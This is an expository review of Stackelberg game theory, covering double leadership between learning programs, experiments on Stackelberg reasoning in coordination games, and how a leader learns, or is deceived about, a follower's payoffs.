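Double leadership can arise between learning programs that never explicitly commit to a strategy. A naive learner improves its strategy in small steps while treating the other player's strategy as fixed. More elaborate programs predict how the other player will adjust and account for that in their own steps. *The Danger Of Arrogance* (Levi, Lu and colleagues, 2024) shows that several of these methods approximate a leader's strategy. They do well against naive learners, which adjust as a follower would, but when two of them play each other, both may try to lead.

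Levi and colleagues call a game non-coincidental if the two players' leader strategies do not form a Nash equilibrium. When best responses and optimal commitments are unique, these are exactly the games that are not Stackelberg-solvable. Levi and colleagues measure a leader's loss by the arrogance penalty, which is the payoff the leader expects minus the payoff it gets when both players lead. In their version of chicken, a player gets 1 for driving straight while the other swerves, and both get −100 if they crash, so the penalty is 101. The penalty is 18 in the quantity duopoly and −0.92 in the price duopoly, where both firms get more than they expected as leaders.

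Their remedy changes what the leader maximises. Each player still assumes that the other will selfishly best-respond, but chooses its own strategy to maximise a welfare function w instead of its own payoff:

maximise w(x, R(x)) over x.

The resulting pair of strategies is a welfare equilibrium. If w is the player's own payoff, which Levi and colleagues call the greedy function, the strategy is the ordinary leader's. The egalitarian function is the lower of the two players' payoffs, and the fairness function is minus the difference between them. When both players use the same function, the payoffs are:

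| Game | Greedy | Egalitarian | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | −100, −100 | −0.01, −0.01 | −0.01, −0.01 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 0, 0 | no clear choice | 0.67, 0.67 |
| Eagle | −4, −1 | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |

In Bach or Stravinsky, two players want to attend the same concert, but each prefers a different one. The egalitarian function doesn't help them choose, because it ranks the two concerts equally. In the Eagle game, the fairness function leads to equal payoffs of zero, although both players could do better. Levi and colleagues know of no single function that works well in every game.

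In the quantity duopoly, an egalitarian leader makes 4 units, since any other output would leave one of the firms with less than 16. If both firms reason this way, they reach the Nash equilibrium. Even a firm that doesn't care about its rival can prefer the egalitarian function. If the rival has fixed 6 units, the firm earns 8 by making 4 and nothing by making 6. If the rival has fixed 4 units, it earns 16 by making 4 and 12 by making 6. Making 6 earns more only against a rival that waits and responds, 18 compared with 16. Levi and colleagues find the same pattern in another game, where the greedy function is worse for a player whichever of the three functions the other uses.

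A learner therefore needs to find out what kind of opponent it faces. Levi and colleagues' program, Welfare Function Search, plays many episodes with different welfare functions and shifts towards those that have earned it the most. In chicken, it soon settled on the greedy function against a naive learner and did as well as an ordinary leader program. When two copies played each other, both abandoned the greedy function and avoided the crash that occurred between two ordinary leader programs. But the method requires repeated episodes against the same opponent, with all strategies reset after each episode, so it doesn't work for players that meet only once.

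The egalitarian and fairness functions also depend on the units of each player's payoff. Doubling the numbers for firm 2's profit would not change the market or either firm's best responses, but an egalitarian firm 1 would make 6 units instead of 4, and an egalitarian firm 2 would make 2.4. Levi and colleagues can remove this dependence by measuring each payoff relative to what the player expected as leader and dividing by the arrogance penalty. Each learner must then work out both players' leader strategies before choosing its own, which makes this version hard to use while the players are still learning the game.

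## Reasoning as a leader when nobody moves first

When both players in the game of chicken commit to going, each gets its worst payoff. In some other games, two players who both reason as leaders reach the outcome they both like best, even if they choose simultaneously and neither can commit. Some psychologists think people coordinate this way, with each person imagining that they move first and the other player responds.

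### The puzzle of the better equilibrium

The simplest game of this kind is Hi-Lo. Two software companies might play it when each has to pick one of two technical standards, their products work together only if the standards match, and one standard is twice as good as the other:

| | H | L |
|---|---|---|
| **H** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **L** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both matching outcomes are Nash equilibria. In a third equilibrium, each player chooses H with probability one third and gets only ⅔ on average. Choosing H seems obviously right, and more than 96 per cent of players did so in experiments that Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues published in 2010.

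Standard game theory nevertheless gives the players no reason to choose H. Colman (2003) sets out the usual assumptions in *Cooperation, psychological game theory, and limitations of rationality in social interaction*. Each player maximises its expected payoff given its beliefs. The game and the players' rationality are common knowledge, so both players know them, know that the other knows them, and so on. Player 1 should therefore choose H if it thinks player 2 will choose H with probability above one third. But player 2 is in the same position, so player 1 can expect H only if player 2 has a reason to expect H from player 1. This argument is circular, and a similar circular argument supports L.

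The fact that the better outcome stands out doesn't explain why players choose it. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert argued in 1989 that a player has reason to choose what stands out only if they expect the other player to do so too. In 1988, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten adopted the axiom that rational players choose an equilibrium that is better for everyone than the others. The axiom describes what people do in Hi-Lo but doesn't explain it, and Harsanyi later dropped it.

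### Imagining that the other player moves second

Colman and Bacharach (1997) proposed an explanation that they called the Stackelberg heuristic. Each player reasons in two steps:

1. It assumes that the other player will anticipate its choice and best-respond, and finds the action that pays it most on that assumption. This is its Stackelberg strategy.
2. It works out the other player's Stackelberg strategy in the same way, and checks whether the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. If they do, it plays its own.

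In Hi-Lo, the other player would answer H with H, giving a payoff of 2, and L with L, giving a payoff of 1. Both players therefore choose H, and this pair of choices passes the check.

The Stag Hunt is a harder case. Two hunters can catch a stag only if both cooperate (C), but either can defect (D) and chase a hare alone:

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **D** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

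A player who assumes the other will anticipate the choice expects C to be met with C, for a payoff of 9, and D to be met with D, for a payoff of 7. Both players therefore choose C, which again passes the test. Without that assumption, C is risky, because it is better than D only if the other player chooses C with probability above 7/8.

In chicken, each player's Stackelberg strategy is to go, but each would rather yield if the other goes, so the two strategies don't form an equilibrium and the theory makes no prediction. Its supporters argue that no prediction is possible here, because at least one player would have a reason to depart from any pair of strategies that isn't an equilibrium.

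Colman and Bacharach proved that every game of common interest, in which both players strictly prefer one outcome to all the others, passes the check and that the heuristic selects that outcome. Other games can pass with a bad result, as the prisoner's dilemma does with mutual defection.

The games that pass are nearly the same as the Stackelberg-solvable games of d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, and the two definitions are equivalent when best responses and Stackelberg strategies are unique. They differ for the game of two friends choosing between equally good cafés, which is Stackelberg-solvable. Colman counts it as unsolvable because the heuristic doesn't determine which café the friends should choose. The rest of this section uses Colman's definition.

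### What the strong version adds

The first step can break down if the other player has two best responses. Colman, Pulford and Lawrence (2014), in *Explaining Strategic Coordination*, give this example:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **B** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

If player 1 chooses A, player 2 gets 2 from either response, so player 1 could get 3 or 0. If player 1 chooses B, player 2 will respond with A and player 1 will get 2, so player 1 can't tell which action is better.

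Colman and colleagues' "strong" version of the theory excludes such games by assuming that whenever one player strictly prefers one of two outcomes, the other player is not indifferent between them. (This use of "strong" is unrelated to the strong, or optimistic, solution described earlier.) They defend the assumption by arguing that people are never completely indifferent to what others get.

This is reasonable, but it leaves open how player 2 breaks the tie. If player 2 cares slightly about player 1's payoff, it responds to A with A. Player 1 then chooses A, player 2's own Stackelberg strategy is also A, and the game is solvable. If player 2 is slightly spiteful, it responds to A with B, so player 1 chooses B. Player 2 still chooses A, and player 1 would rather have chosen A too, so the game is not solvable.

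### Tests in symmetric games

In *Stackelberg reasoning in mixed-motive games*, Colman and Stirk (1998) asked 100 people to play all 12 symmetric two-by-two games that differ in how the players rank the outcomes. In the nine solvable games, which include the Stag Hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, players significantly favoured their Stackelberg strategies. The three unsolvable games include chicken and the battle of the sexes (also called Bach or Stravinsky).

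In six of those nine games, however, the Stackelberg strategy is also strictly dominant, so players could have chosen it simply because it is always the better action. The Stag Hunt is one of the three games where it is not strictly dominant, and 79 per cent of players chose C. The reasons players gave are also evidence against leadership reasoning, because in solvable games they more often mentioned dominance and maximising the two players' joint payoff.

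*Strong Stackelberg reasoning in symmetric games* (Pulford, Colman and Lawrence, 2014) therefore used three-by-three games. In the first experiment, 72 people each played 12 games with the same partner. The researchers analysed ten of these games, six solvable and four unsolvable. They left out two games in which the Stackelberg strategy was at least as good as both alternatives whatever the other player did.

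Players chose their Stackelberg strategies 65 per cent of the time in solvable games and 59 per cent in unsolvable ones, which is not a significant difference. (The difference is described as significant in both experiments in the paper's discussion, but this contradicts the results reported for the first.) In four of the solvable games, 78 to 89 per cent of players chose the Stackelberg strategy. In the other two, where the solution paid each player 1 instead of 3, the shares were 21 and 39 per cent.

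The second experiment had 127 participants and 14 new games, half of them solvable and none with dominated actions. Players saw no results until the end, and most saw the rows and columns in a shuffled order. They chose the Stackelberg strategy 67 per cent of the time in solvable games and 46 per cent in unsolvable ones, a highly significant difference. In six of the seven solvable games, significantly more than a third of players chose it. This was true of only three unsolvable games, and the other four were close to chance.

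Pulford and colleagues argue that only their theory predicts a gap between the two kinds of game. But the games also differed in what the players would get if both chose their Stackelberg strategies. Sorting the results by that payoff gives:

| Payoff to each player | Stackelberg choices in solvable games (%) | Stackelberg choices in unsolvable games (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75, 89, 94, 69, 45, 73 | 71, 71 |
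| 2 | – | 36, 59, 33 |
| 1 | 28 | 26, 28 |

When the payoff is 3, the average is 74 per cent in solvable games and 71 per cent in unsolvable ones. When it is 1, the averages are 28 and 27 per cent. Most of the gap seems to come from the solvable games having better payoffs, and little from the Nash check. A regression by Pulford and colleagues found no separate effect of this payoff, but it also included a term for each game, which already accounts for any difference between games.

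They also collected a written reason for every choice, 1,778 in all. The most common type was guessing what the other player would do and choosing accordingly, which made up 24 per cent of reasons in solvable games and 31 per cent in unsolvable ones. Pulford and colleagues treat this as weak support, since other kinds of strategic reasoning need such guesses too. The support may be even weaker, because a player who predicts the other's action and best-responds to it is reasoning as a follower. One typical answer was that the other person might choose B for the highest return, "so I choose A". A leader would instead ask how the other player would respond to A.

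### Level-k and team reasoning

Two other theories explain why people choose H in Hi-Lo. In level-k theory, players differ in how many steps ahead they think. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player best-responds to a level-0 player, a level-2 player best-responds to a level-1 player, and so on. Cognitive hierarchy theory is similar, but each player best-responds to a mixture of all the lower levels. Both theories assume that players above level 0 always think the other player reasons less deeply than they do.

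In team reasoning, a player asks which outcome would be best for the two players together, usually the one with the highest total payoff, and plays its part in it. This changes the question the player asks, whereas merely caring about the total changes only the payoffs. If each company in Hi-Lo valued the sum of both payoffs, the numbers would double to 4 and 2, and neither company would have any more reason than before to expect the other to choose H. However, payoffs in game theory are already supposed to include any concern for the other player, so it isn't clear why a player should maximise something else.

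The three theories give different advice in familiar games:

| Game | Stackelberg reasoning | Level 1 | Team reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-Lo | H | H | H |
| Stag Hunt | C | D | C |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |
| Chicken | no prediction | Yield | Yield |

In the Stag Hunt, a level-1 player expects 4.5 from C and 7.5 from D, so it defects, and players at all higher levels then defect too. In Colman and Stirk's experiment, 79 per cent of players chose C, which seems to be evidence against this prediction only if the experiment's payoffs resembled the ones above. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in the same order, C and D both average 2.5, and a level-1 player has no preference.

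### Tests in asymmetric games

Symmetric games are poor at separating the theories. In five of the seven solvable games in Pulford and colleagues' second experiment, for example, team reasoning predicted the same choice as Stackelberg reasoning. Colman and colleagues therefore designed eight three-by-three games and four four-by-four games, all solvable and all but one asymmetric. In the first of them, player 1 faces these payoffs:

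| Player 1's action | Payoff against A, B and C | Average | Other player's best response | Payoff after that response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 1, 0 | 1.33 | A | 3 |
| B | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | B | 2 |
| C | 2, 1, 2 | 1.67 | C | 2 |

Players should choose A under Stackelberg reasoning and B under level-1 reasoning. Under team reasoning they should choose C, because their total payoff is highest, at 7, when both choose C. Of 68 players, 25 chose A, 28 chose B and 15 chose C, which is not significantly different from random choice.

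Colman and colleagues ran the 12 games with these 68 players and then with 59 others, who also played versions with 3 added to every payoff. They estimated how often players followed each theory:

| | Three-by-three games | Four-by-four games |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 37–46% | 46–50% |
| Stackelberg reasoning | 31–36% | 17–19% |
| Team reasoning | 13–20% | 26–27% |

They conclude that each theory explains part of the behaviour, and that players give up Stackelberg reasoning in larger games because it takes more effort. A player has to remember the other player's best response to each of its own actions, do the same from the other player's side, and then check the result.

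The evidence for Stackelberg reasoning here is weaker than the table suggests. In each of the smaller games, two of the four theories tested (the fourth was level 2) predicted the same action, so the researchers had to estimate how many of those choices to attribute to each theory. In four of these games, no other theory predicted the same action as Stackelberg reasoning. With the original payoffs, 36 per cent of the first group and 39 per cent of the second chose that action, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random choice. In the larger games, where each theory predicted a different action, players chose the Stackelberg action less often than the 25 per cent expected from random choice.

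Many players may have used a simpler rule than any of these theories describe. When the first group rated possible reasons on a scale from 1 to 7, they rated avoiding a payoff of zero highest (5.56), followed by predicting the other player's choice (5.44) and maximising the joint payoff (5.25). Picking at random among the actions that avoid a zero would match level 1 in almost half of cases. Yet adding 3 to every payoff, which removed the zeros, changed the players' choices very little, so they may have been avoiding the lowest number in the table rather than zero specifically.

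### Coordinating on the odd one out

Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, suspected that payoff tables of this size were too hard for the participants, so they used a simpler display. Each of 126 students in Trento saw three circles, each containing a pair of payoffs. If both players chose the same circle, they received the payoffs inside it, and otherwise they got nothing. Two of the circles had identical or mirrored payoffs, and the third was different.

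Team reasoning recommends the odd circle in all 18 games. Players who aim for one of the other two can't tell which one to choose, so they match only half the time. Level-k theory often recommends one of those two, because they contain the highest payoff. Four of the games were:

| Payoffs in the three circles | Level-k favours odd circle | Stackelberg reasoning | Chose odd circle |
|---|---|---|---|
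| (10, 10), (10, 10), (9, 9) | no | no prediction | 14% |
| (10, 9), (9, 10), (9, 9) | no | no prediction | 69% |
| (11, 9), (9, 11), (10, 10) | no | no prediction | 89% |
| (10, 9), (9, 10), (11, 11) | yes | odd circle | 97% |

Faillo and colleagues counted a theory as successful in a game if the share of players choosing the odd circle differed from one third in the direction the theory predicted. Team reasoning succeeded in 11 games and level-k theory in 12, and both failed in two. Players were more likely to choose the odd circle when it paid both players equally, and less likely when the other two circles were both better for each player. The researchers conclude that people use both kinds of reasoning, depending partly on the payoffs.

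They didn't test Stackelberg reasoning, but its predictions are easy to work out. The best response to any circle is to choose the same one, so a player who expects to be anticipated picks the circle with their own highest payoff. In the second and third games above, player 1 picks the first circle and player 2 picks the second, so their choices don't match and the check fails. In the first game, two circles tie. Only four of the 18 games are solvable, and in those between 71 and 97 per cent of players chose the odd circle, which the other two theories also predict. Most players chose the same circle in the second and third games too, so they must have had some way of coordinating that the Stackelberg heuristic doesn't provide.

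### Whether the heuristic gives a reason

A player in a simultaneous game who really expects a response to their choice makes the mistake that critics found in conjectural variations. Pulford and colleagues offer two defences. The first is that game theory requires only that players' beliefs be consistent. The second is that players don't have to believe the other will anticipate them. They can simulate this mentally, just as people often judge how likely an event is by imagining how it would unfold.

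The second defence makes the theory more plausible as psychology but removes its justification. A player who doesn't expect to be anticipated needs another reason to expect the other player to choose H with probability above one third. In 2003 Colman wrote that team reasoning and Stackelberg reasoning both solve the problem but require nonstandard assumptions. The 2014 papers present the theory as compatible with the standard assumptions, but Colman's earlier description seems more accurate.

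Pulford and colleagues also appeal to the auxiliary games of von Neumann and Morgenstern, in which one player chooses knowing the other's strategy. This precedent is weaker than it looks, because in a zero-sum game a player who assumes the other will anticipate its choice learns what payoff it can guarantee itself. In Hi-Lo and the Stag Hunt, the other player's best response is the one the leader hopes for, and choosing C guarantees the leader nothing. If 79 per cent of players chose C in the Stag Hunt above, C would earn less on average than D, 7.11 against 7.79.

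In a 2003 critique of team and Stackelberg reasoning, the economist Herbert Gintis relied instead on the principle of insufficient reason, under which a player who knows nothing about the other's choice should treat H and L as equally likely. H then has an expected payoff of 1 and L has ½, so the player chooses H. Colman and colleagues reply that the argument contradicts itself. If it were valid, the other player would follow it too and choose H for certain, so the probability of H couldn't be one half.

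Gintis's argument could still hold despite this reply if the player only starts from a probability of one half and then revises it, since H remains the best choice after the revision. But the player is then reasoning much as in level-k theory, and the Stag Hunt raises the same problem, because equal probabilities favour D there and further revision only strengthens the case for D. So the principle can explain Hi-Lo, but not why people would choose the better equilibrium in general.

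### Treating one's own choice as evidence

Colman and Bacharach suggested that evidential reasoning might justify the heuristic. A player who reasons this way judges an action by the outcomes they should expect given that they take it, whether or not the action causes those outcomes. The psychologist Joachim Krueger and others developed social projection theory, which applies this idea to people who expect others to choose as they do.

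The theory uses a calculation from statistics. Suppose an urn contains red and black balls in unknown proportions, with every proportion equally likely. After you draw one red ball and put it back, the probability that the next draw is red is ⅔. If a player's own choice is like that first ball, the other player will match it with probability ⅔. In Hi-Lo, H then has an expected payoff of 4/3 and L has one of ⅔. In the Stag Hunt, however, C has an expected payoff of 6 and D has one of 7⅓. The probability of a match would have to exceed 80 per cent for C to be the better choice.

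Expecting to be copied also differs from expecting a best response. The two expectations lead to the same choices in Hi-Lo and the Stag Hunt, but a player who is sure of being copied cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma and yields in chicken.

Colman and colleagues object that a player's own choice adds almost nothing to what the player has already learned from dealing with other people, and that the expectation can't explain the choice because it arises only afterward. Krueger answers that players consider each action in turn and ask what would follow if they took it. Colman and colleagues doubt that an action someone merely considers is evidence of anything. The Stackelberg heuristic compares actions in the same way, so this objection also applies to it if evidential reasoning is its justification.

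Evidential reasoning does at least give the Nash check a purpose. A player certain of being anticipated would skip the check and go in chicken, while a player certain of not being anticipated would skip the first step. Suppose instead that each player takes its own choice as evidence that the other has predicted it and best-responded. Both can be right in Hi-Lo, but in chicken both go, each expecting the other to yield, and both are wrong. The check identifies the games in which the two expectations can both be true, but it can't show that they are, because that depends on how well two people who have never met can predict each other.

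## When the leader does not know the response function

Firm 1 chose 6 units because it knew how firm 2 would respond to every output. A leader without this knowledge can try different commitments and observe the responses, if it faces the same follower often enough.

In the duopoly, two replies may be enough to learn the response function. Suppose firm 1 knows only that firm 2's response function is a straight line. It makes 2 units and sees firm 2 make 5, then makes 8 and sees firm 2 make 2. The only line through both points is q2 = (12 − q1)/2. Replies in finite games carry less information, because the follower gives the same reply to every commitment in a region, called an inverse response set. The leader learns from a reply which set its commitment is in, but not how far the commitment is from the set's border.

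### Finding the borders

Suppose the leader in the game with U and D doesn't know the follower's payoffs. The follower plays L when the leader commits to U and R when the leader commits to D, so the reply must switch at some probability of U in between. The leader can search for that probability by committing to the midpoint of the remaining interval and observing the reply, which halves the interval each time. After ten such commitments, the leader knows the switching point to within 0.001 and can get at least 2.499 of the possible 2.5 by committing to a probability just on R's side of it.

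The search can be exact if the follower's payoffs have limited precision. If these payoffs are whole numbers from 0 to 10, the border is a fraction with a denominator of at most 20. Two different such fractions are at least 1/380 apart, so after nine halvings the interval contains only one of them.

With three leader actions the borders are lines, and with more they are planes or their higher-dimensional counterparts. In 2009 Joshua Letchford, Vincent Conitzer and Kamesh Munagala showed how to find them by the same halving method. The leader takes two commitments that produce different replies and searches the segment between them for a point on a border. It then searches short segments around that point until it has enough points to determine the whole border.

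Noticing that a region exists is harder. In the earlier game where M gives the follower a payoff of 0.501, M's region is so narrow that a random commitment falls in it only about once in 500 tries. A leader who searches for the exact point where the follower stops playing L will find M, because M's region begins there.

*Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To* (Peng, Shen and colleagues, 2019) extends this idea to any number of leader actions. For each response seen so far, the leader tracks the largest region that the known borders allow and tests its corners. If every corner produces that response, the whole region does, because the set of leader strategies that produce a given response is convex. Otherwise, the leader has discovered a new response or a missing border. Testing corners avoids a problem with the 2009 method, which could need a number of queries exponential in the precision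 of the payoffs, even with two leader actions.

But a region can have many corners. If the leader has m actions and the follower has n, the upper limit is the number of ways to choose m things from m + n, which is 20 when each player has three actions and about 138 billion when each has twenty. Peng and colleagues prove that some games require exponentially many queries whatever method the leader uses, because an undiscovered region may lie at any corner. The approach is therefore practical when at least one player has few actions.

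The follower is also indifferent between actions at the corners, so a reply there may be misleading. Peng and colleagues assumed that the follower would break ties however the algorithm needed. Bacchiocchi, Bollini and colleagues (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games*, drop this assumption by testing a point slightly inside each corner. They also found that the earlier method could fail in some games, and could take exponential time if it drew random commitments with too many digits. With their method, the leader can choose any probability of success below 1, and the number of queries is still polynomial when either player's number of actions is fixed.

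In security games, the structure of the payoffs reduces the number of queries the leader needs. The method of Peng and colleagues needs a number of queries that grows with the cube of the number of targets. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) reduces this to roughly the number of targets.

### What exact best responses hide

Even a leader who has found every border doesn't know the follower's payoffs, because the follower's responses stay the same if we multiply all its payoffs by a positive number or add a constant to its payoffs in one row. In the game with U and D, the follower gets 1 and 0 in the top row and 0 and 1 in the bottom row. If it got 13 and 3 in the top row and 0 and 10 in the bottom row instead, it would still switch from L to R at one half.

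The leader can choose a commitment without the missing information, but it needs some of it to offer payments, because doubling the follower's payoffs doubles the payment needed to induce any response that isn't already its best. The constants in each row also determine whether the follower would rather face U or D, and the leader can't learn that preference from the follower's replies to either one.

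The leader also can't learn from exact best responses how bad the unused actions are for the follower. In the original game with L, M and R, if M gives the follower a payoff of 0.4, the follower never plays it, and the leader would see the same replies if that payoff were −100.

### Why noisy replies can be more informative

People don't always choose their best response, and they tend to make small mistakes more often than large ones. The quantal response model describes this by giving each action y a probability proportional to

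e^(λ × u2(x, y)),

where λ measures how sensitive the follower is to its payoffs. At λ = 0 it chooses at random, and as λ grows it approaches an exact best response. (The follower with a Kullback-Leibler penalty behaves in this way if its reference strategy gives every action the same probability.)

Suppose the leader commits to U in the game where L, M and R pay the follower 1, 0.4 and 0:

| λ | L | M | R |
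|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 2 | 69.6% | 21.0% | 9.4% |
| 7.6 | 98.9% | 1.0% | 0.05% |
| No mistakes | 100% | 0 | 0 |

With λ = 2, the follower plays L about 3.3 times as often as M. The logarithm of this ratio is 1.2, and dividing it by λ gives 0.6, the payoff difference between L and M. The leader can now observe M and can measure this difference without searching for a border.

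Wu, Shen and colleagues, in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (2022), prove that a leader with m actions who sees the follower's exact response probabilities needs only m commitments, such as playing each action in turn, however many actions the follower has. These commitments reveal the follower's payoffs up to an additive constant in each row. A leader who sees only one follower action at a time must estimate the probabilities, but the number of observations needed is still polynomial in the number of actions.

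The advantage depends on how noisy the follower is. Wu and colleagues cite experiments with people that estimated λ at 7.6, or between 4 and 16, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. At 7.6, the follower in the table plays R about once in 2,000 rounds, so measuring R's payoff takes many rounds. A follower with λ close to 0 is also hard to learn from, because its choices barely depend on its payoffs. The leader also has to know λ, because the follower's choice frequencies determine only λ multiplied by the payoff differences.

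The hidden payoffs can matter a great deal once the follower makes mistakes. Wu and colleagues give this example:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 100, 0.9 | 0.9, 1 |
| **Bottom** | −99, 0.9 | 1.1, 1 |

A follower that never errs plays Right, so the leader should choose Bottom and get 1.1. With λ = 7.6, the follower plays Left about 32 per cent of the time, because Left is only 0.1 worse for it than Right. On average, the leader then gets −30.8 from Bottom and 32.5 from Top.

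### Misreporting payoffs before play

So far, the follower has revealed its payoffs without considering how the leader will use them. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet also studied players who announce their payoffs before a game and then play a Nash equilibrium of the announced game. Each player can lie because the others don't know its payoffs.

Suppose the price is 16 minus total output and each firm pays 4 per unit, which gives the same profits as in the original duopoly. If both firms report their costs honestly, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If firm 1 instead claims that its cost is only 1, then in the equilibrium of the announced game firm 1 makes 6 units and firm 2 makes 3. Firm 1 earns 18, the same profit it would earn as the leader, without having to move first.

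Firm 1's lie changes its own apparent response line but not firm 2's. Whatever firm 1 announces, the outcome therefore lies on firm 2's response line, and the best such outcome for firm 1 is its Stackelberg point. A player gains nothing by lying if the honest equilibrium already gives it its Stackelberg payoff. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet conclude that honesty is an equilibrium exactly when the honest outcome is a Stackelberg point for every player, which is possible only in Stackelberg-solvable games. Their result assumes that the players never agree on an equilibrium when another is better for all of them, and that each player has a lie that would produce its own Stackelberg point.

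The duopoly fails the test, so both firms are tempted to lie about their costs. If each picks its best lie given the other's, both claim a cost of 1.6, make 4.8 units and earn 11.52. The outcome is the same as when both firms held conjectures of −½, and both earn less than if they had reported honestly.

### Feigned responses

A follower can tell the same kind of lie through its replies. If it knows that the leader is learning, it can respond as if it had other payoffs, and the leader will then choose the best commitment against a follower that doesn't exist. Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, illustrate this with a game of the following form:

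| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 0 | 0, 0.1 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 1 | 0, 0.1 |

If the leader plays Top with probability x, the follower expects 1 − x from Left and 0.1 from Right. An honest follower plays Left if x is at most 0.9. The leader therefore commits to x = 0.9 and gets 0.9, and the follower gets 0.1.

Now suppose the follower responds as if its payoff from Right were 0.9. It plays Left only when x is at most 0.1, so the leader learns to commit to 0.1. The leader then gets 0.1 and the follower gets 0.9, the reverse of what they get when the follower responds honestly.

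Pretending lowers the follower's payoff only while the leader is learning. For example, when the leader tries x = 0.5, the follower plays Right and gets 0.1 instead of 0.5. Once the leader settles on x = 0.1, Left is the follower's true best response, so the follower no longer has to pretend. It gains 0.8 in every later round, and its behaviour does not reveal the pretence.

Birmpas and colleagues prove that a follower can make an outcome the leader's optimistic solution by faking its payoffs if and only if that outcome gives the leader at least its maximin payoff, the most the leader can guarantee itself. The condition is necessary because a leader offered less would use its maximin strategy instead.

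To see why it is sufficient, suppose the follower wants the outcome (x, y). It could play y in response to x, and respond to every other commitment with the action that is worst for the leader. The leader could then do no better than x. No ordinary payoffs would produce this pattern, so it might look suspicious. Birmpas and colleagues therefore construct false payoffs that have the same effect. Roughly, the follower pretends that it aims to hurt the leader, except that it also likes y wherever y gives the leader no more than (x, y) does.

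A follower can benefit from feigning a response function, much as a leader can benefit from announcing a rule. To find the best function to feign, the follower solves one linear program for each of its own actions. Each program maximises the follower's true payoff, subject to the leader getting at least its own maximin payoff.

The leader may also be indifferent between several commitments in the false game. In the example, its maximin payoff is 0, so the follower could in principle get 1. But if the follower pretended that Right gave it exactly 1, no commitment would give the leader more than 0, so the leader would have no reason to choose the one the follower wanted. Birmpas and colleagues (2021) show that the follower can avoid such ties by giving up an arbitrarily small amount, here by pretending that Right gave it 0.99.

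These results assume that the follower knows the leader's payoffs. Chen and colleagues show that a follower without this knowledge can still find the best lie in polynomial time if it can report many different false payoffs and see the leader's commitment to each. This works only if the leader treats each report as coming from a different follower, which is plausible for an online platform whose users can open new accounts. If the leader expects to be deceived, computing its best defence is NP-hard.

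### Making deception unprofitable

A lie costs the follower something now and pays off only when the leader acts on it. Haghtalab and colleagues therefore have the leader react slowly. Suppose the follower's payoffs are between 0 and 1 and it has a discount factor of γ. If the leader waits D rounds before using what it has seen, a lie can increase the follower's later payoffs by at most

γ^D + γ^(D+1) + … = γ^D/(1 − γ).

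The follower never gives up more than this amount in the current round. Keeping the amount below 0.1 takes a delay of 44 rounds when γ = 0.9 and 688 rounds when γ = 0.99.

If the follower in the last example won't sacrifice more than 0.1, it must play Left whenever x is below 0.8, because it would lose more than that by playing Right. The leader can then get almost 0.8, compared with the 0.1 it got when the follower was more patient. The follower may still misrepresent its best response when it loses little by doing so, so the leader needs a learning method that tolerates near-best responses, as the robust commitments discussed earlier do.

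This defence requires the leader to be more patient than the follower, and it slows learning even when the follower is honest. The leader also has to know roughly how patient the follower is, although Haghtalab and colleagues remove this requirement for security games and pricing.

### Steering a follower that is also learning

A follower may not know its best response at first, or may not see the leader's commitment at all. It can still learn from experience by playing the same game many times. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, study a leader facing such a follower over T rounds, in which both choose simultaneously and then see each other's mixed strategies. The follower's regret is the amount by which it would have done better with the best single action in hindsight:

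max over y of Σt u2(xt, y) − Σt u2(xt, yt).

A follower is called no-regret if, whatever the leader does, its total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, so that its average regret per round approaches zero.

If the leader plays the same mixed strategy in every round, such a follower has to best-respond in almost all of them. A leader who knows the follower's payoffs can therefore commit in effect by repeating itself. In the game with U and D, suppose it plays D with probability ½ + d. This costs it d per round compared with the ideal 2.5. The follower adds 2d to its regret each time it plays L, so if its total regret is at most f, it plays L in at most f/(2d) rounds. Each of those rounds costs the leader another 2, and its total loss is at most

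d × T + f/d.

The best d is √(f/T), which gives a loss of 2√(f × T). With a million rounds and a regret of 1,000, d is about 0.03 and the leader averages at least 2.43. Zhang and colleagues show that no leader can improve on this rate of loss in general.

A leader who doesn't know the follower's payoffs may be unable to do this. Zhang and colleagues prove it with two games in which the leader has the same payoffs:

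| Outcome | Leader | Follower in game 1 | Follower in game 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top, Left | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Top, Right | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Bottom, Left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom, Right | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

In game 1 the follower always prefers Right, so the leader should play Bottom and get 0.1. In game 2 the leader should play each row with probability one half, which makes the follower willing to play Left and gives the leader 0.5.

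Suppose the follower plays Right in every round of both games. To do well in game 1, the leader must play Bottom almost all the time. It sees the same replies in both games, so it plays the same way in game 2, where it keeps getting 0.1 when it could have had 0.5. The follower has almost no regret in game 2, because Right is its best response to Bottom.

The leader could experiment with Top, but the follower can keep playing Right until the leader's losses from experimenting exceed a threshold, and only then start an ordinary learning algorithm. The threshold grows more slowly than T, so the follower still has no regret, but faster than the loss the leader can tolerate in game 1. With a million rounds and a leader who plans to lose about 1,000 to experiments, the follower would keep playing Right until the loss reached about 32,000.

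The proof tailors the follower's stubbornness to the leader it faces. It therefore shows that no method works against every no-regret follower, but not that common learning programs prevent a leader from learning their payoffs in this way. Zhang and colleagues mention an earlier result that a leader can learn to steer followers that meet a stricter standard of low regret over every stretch of rounds, not only over the whole game. The stubborn follower would fail that standard during a long run of Top.

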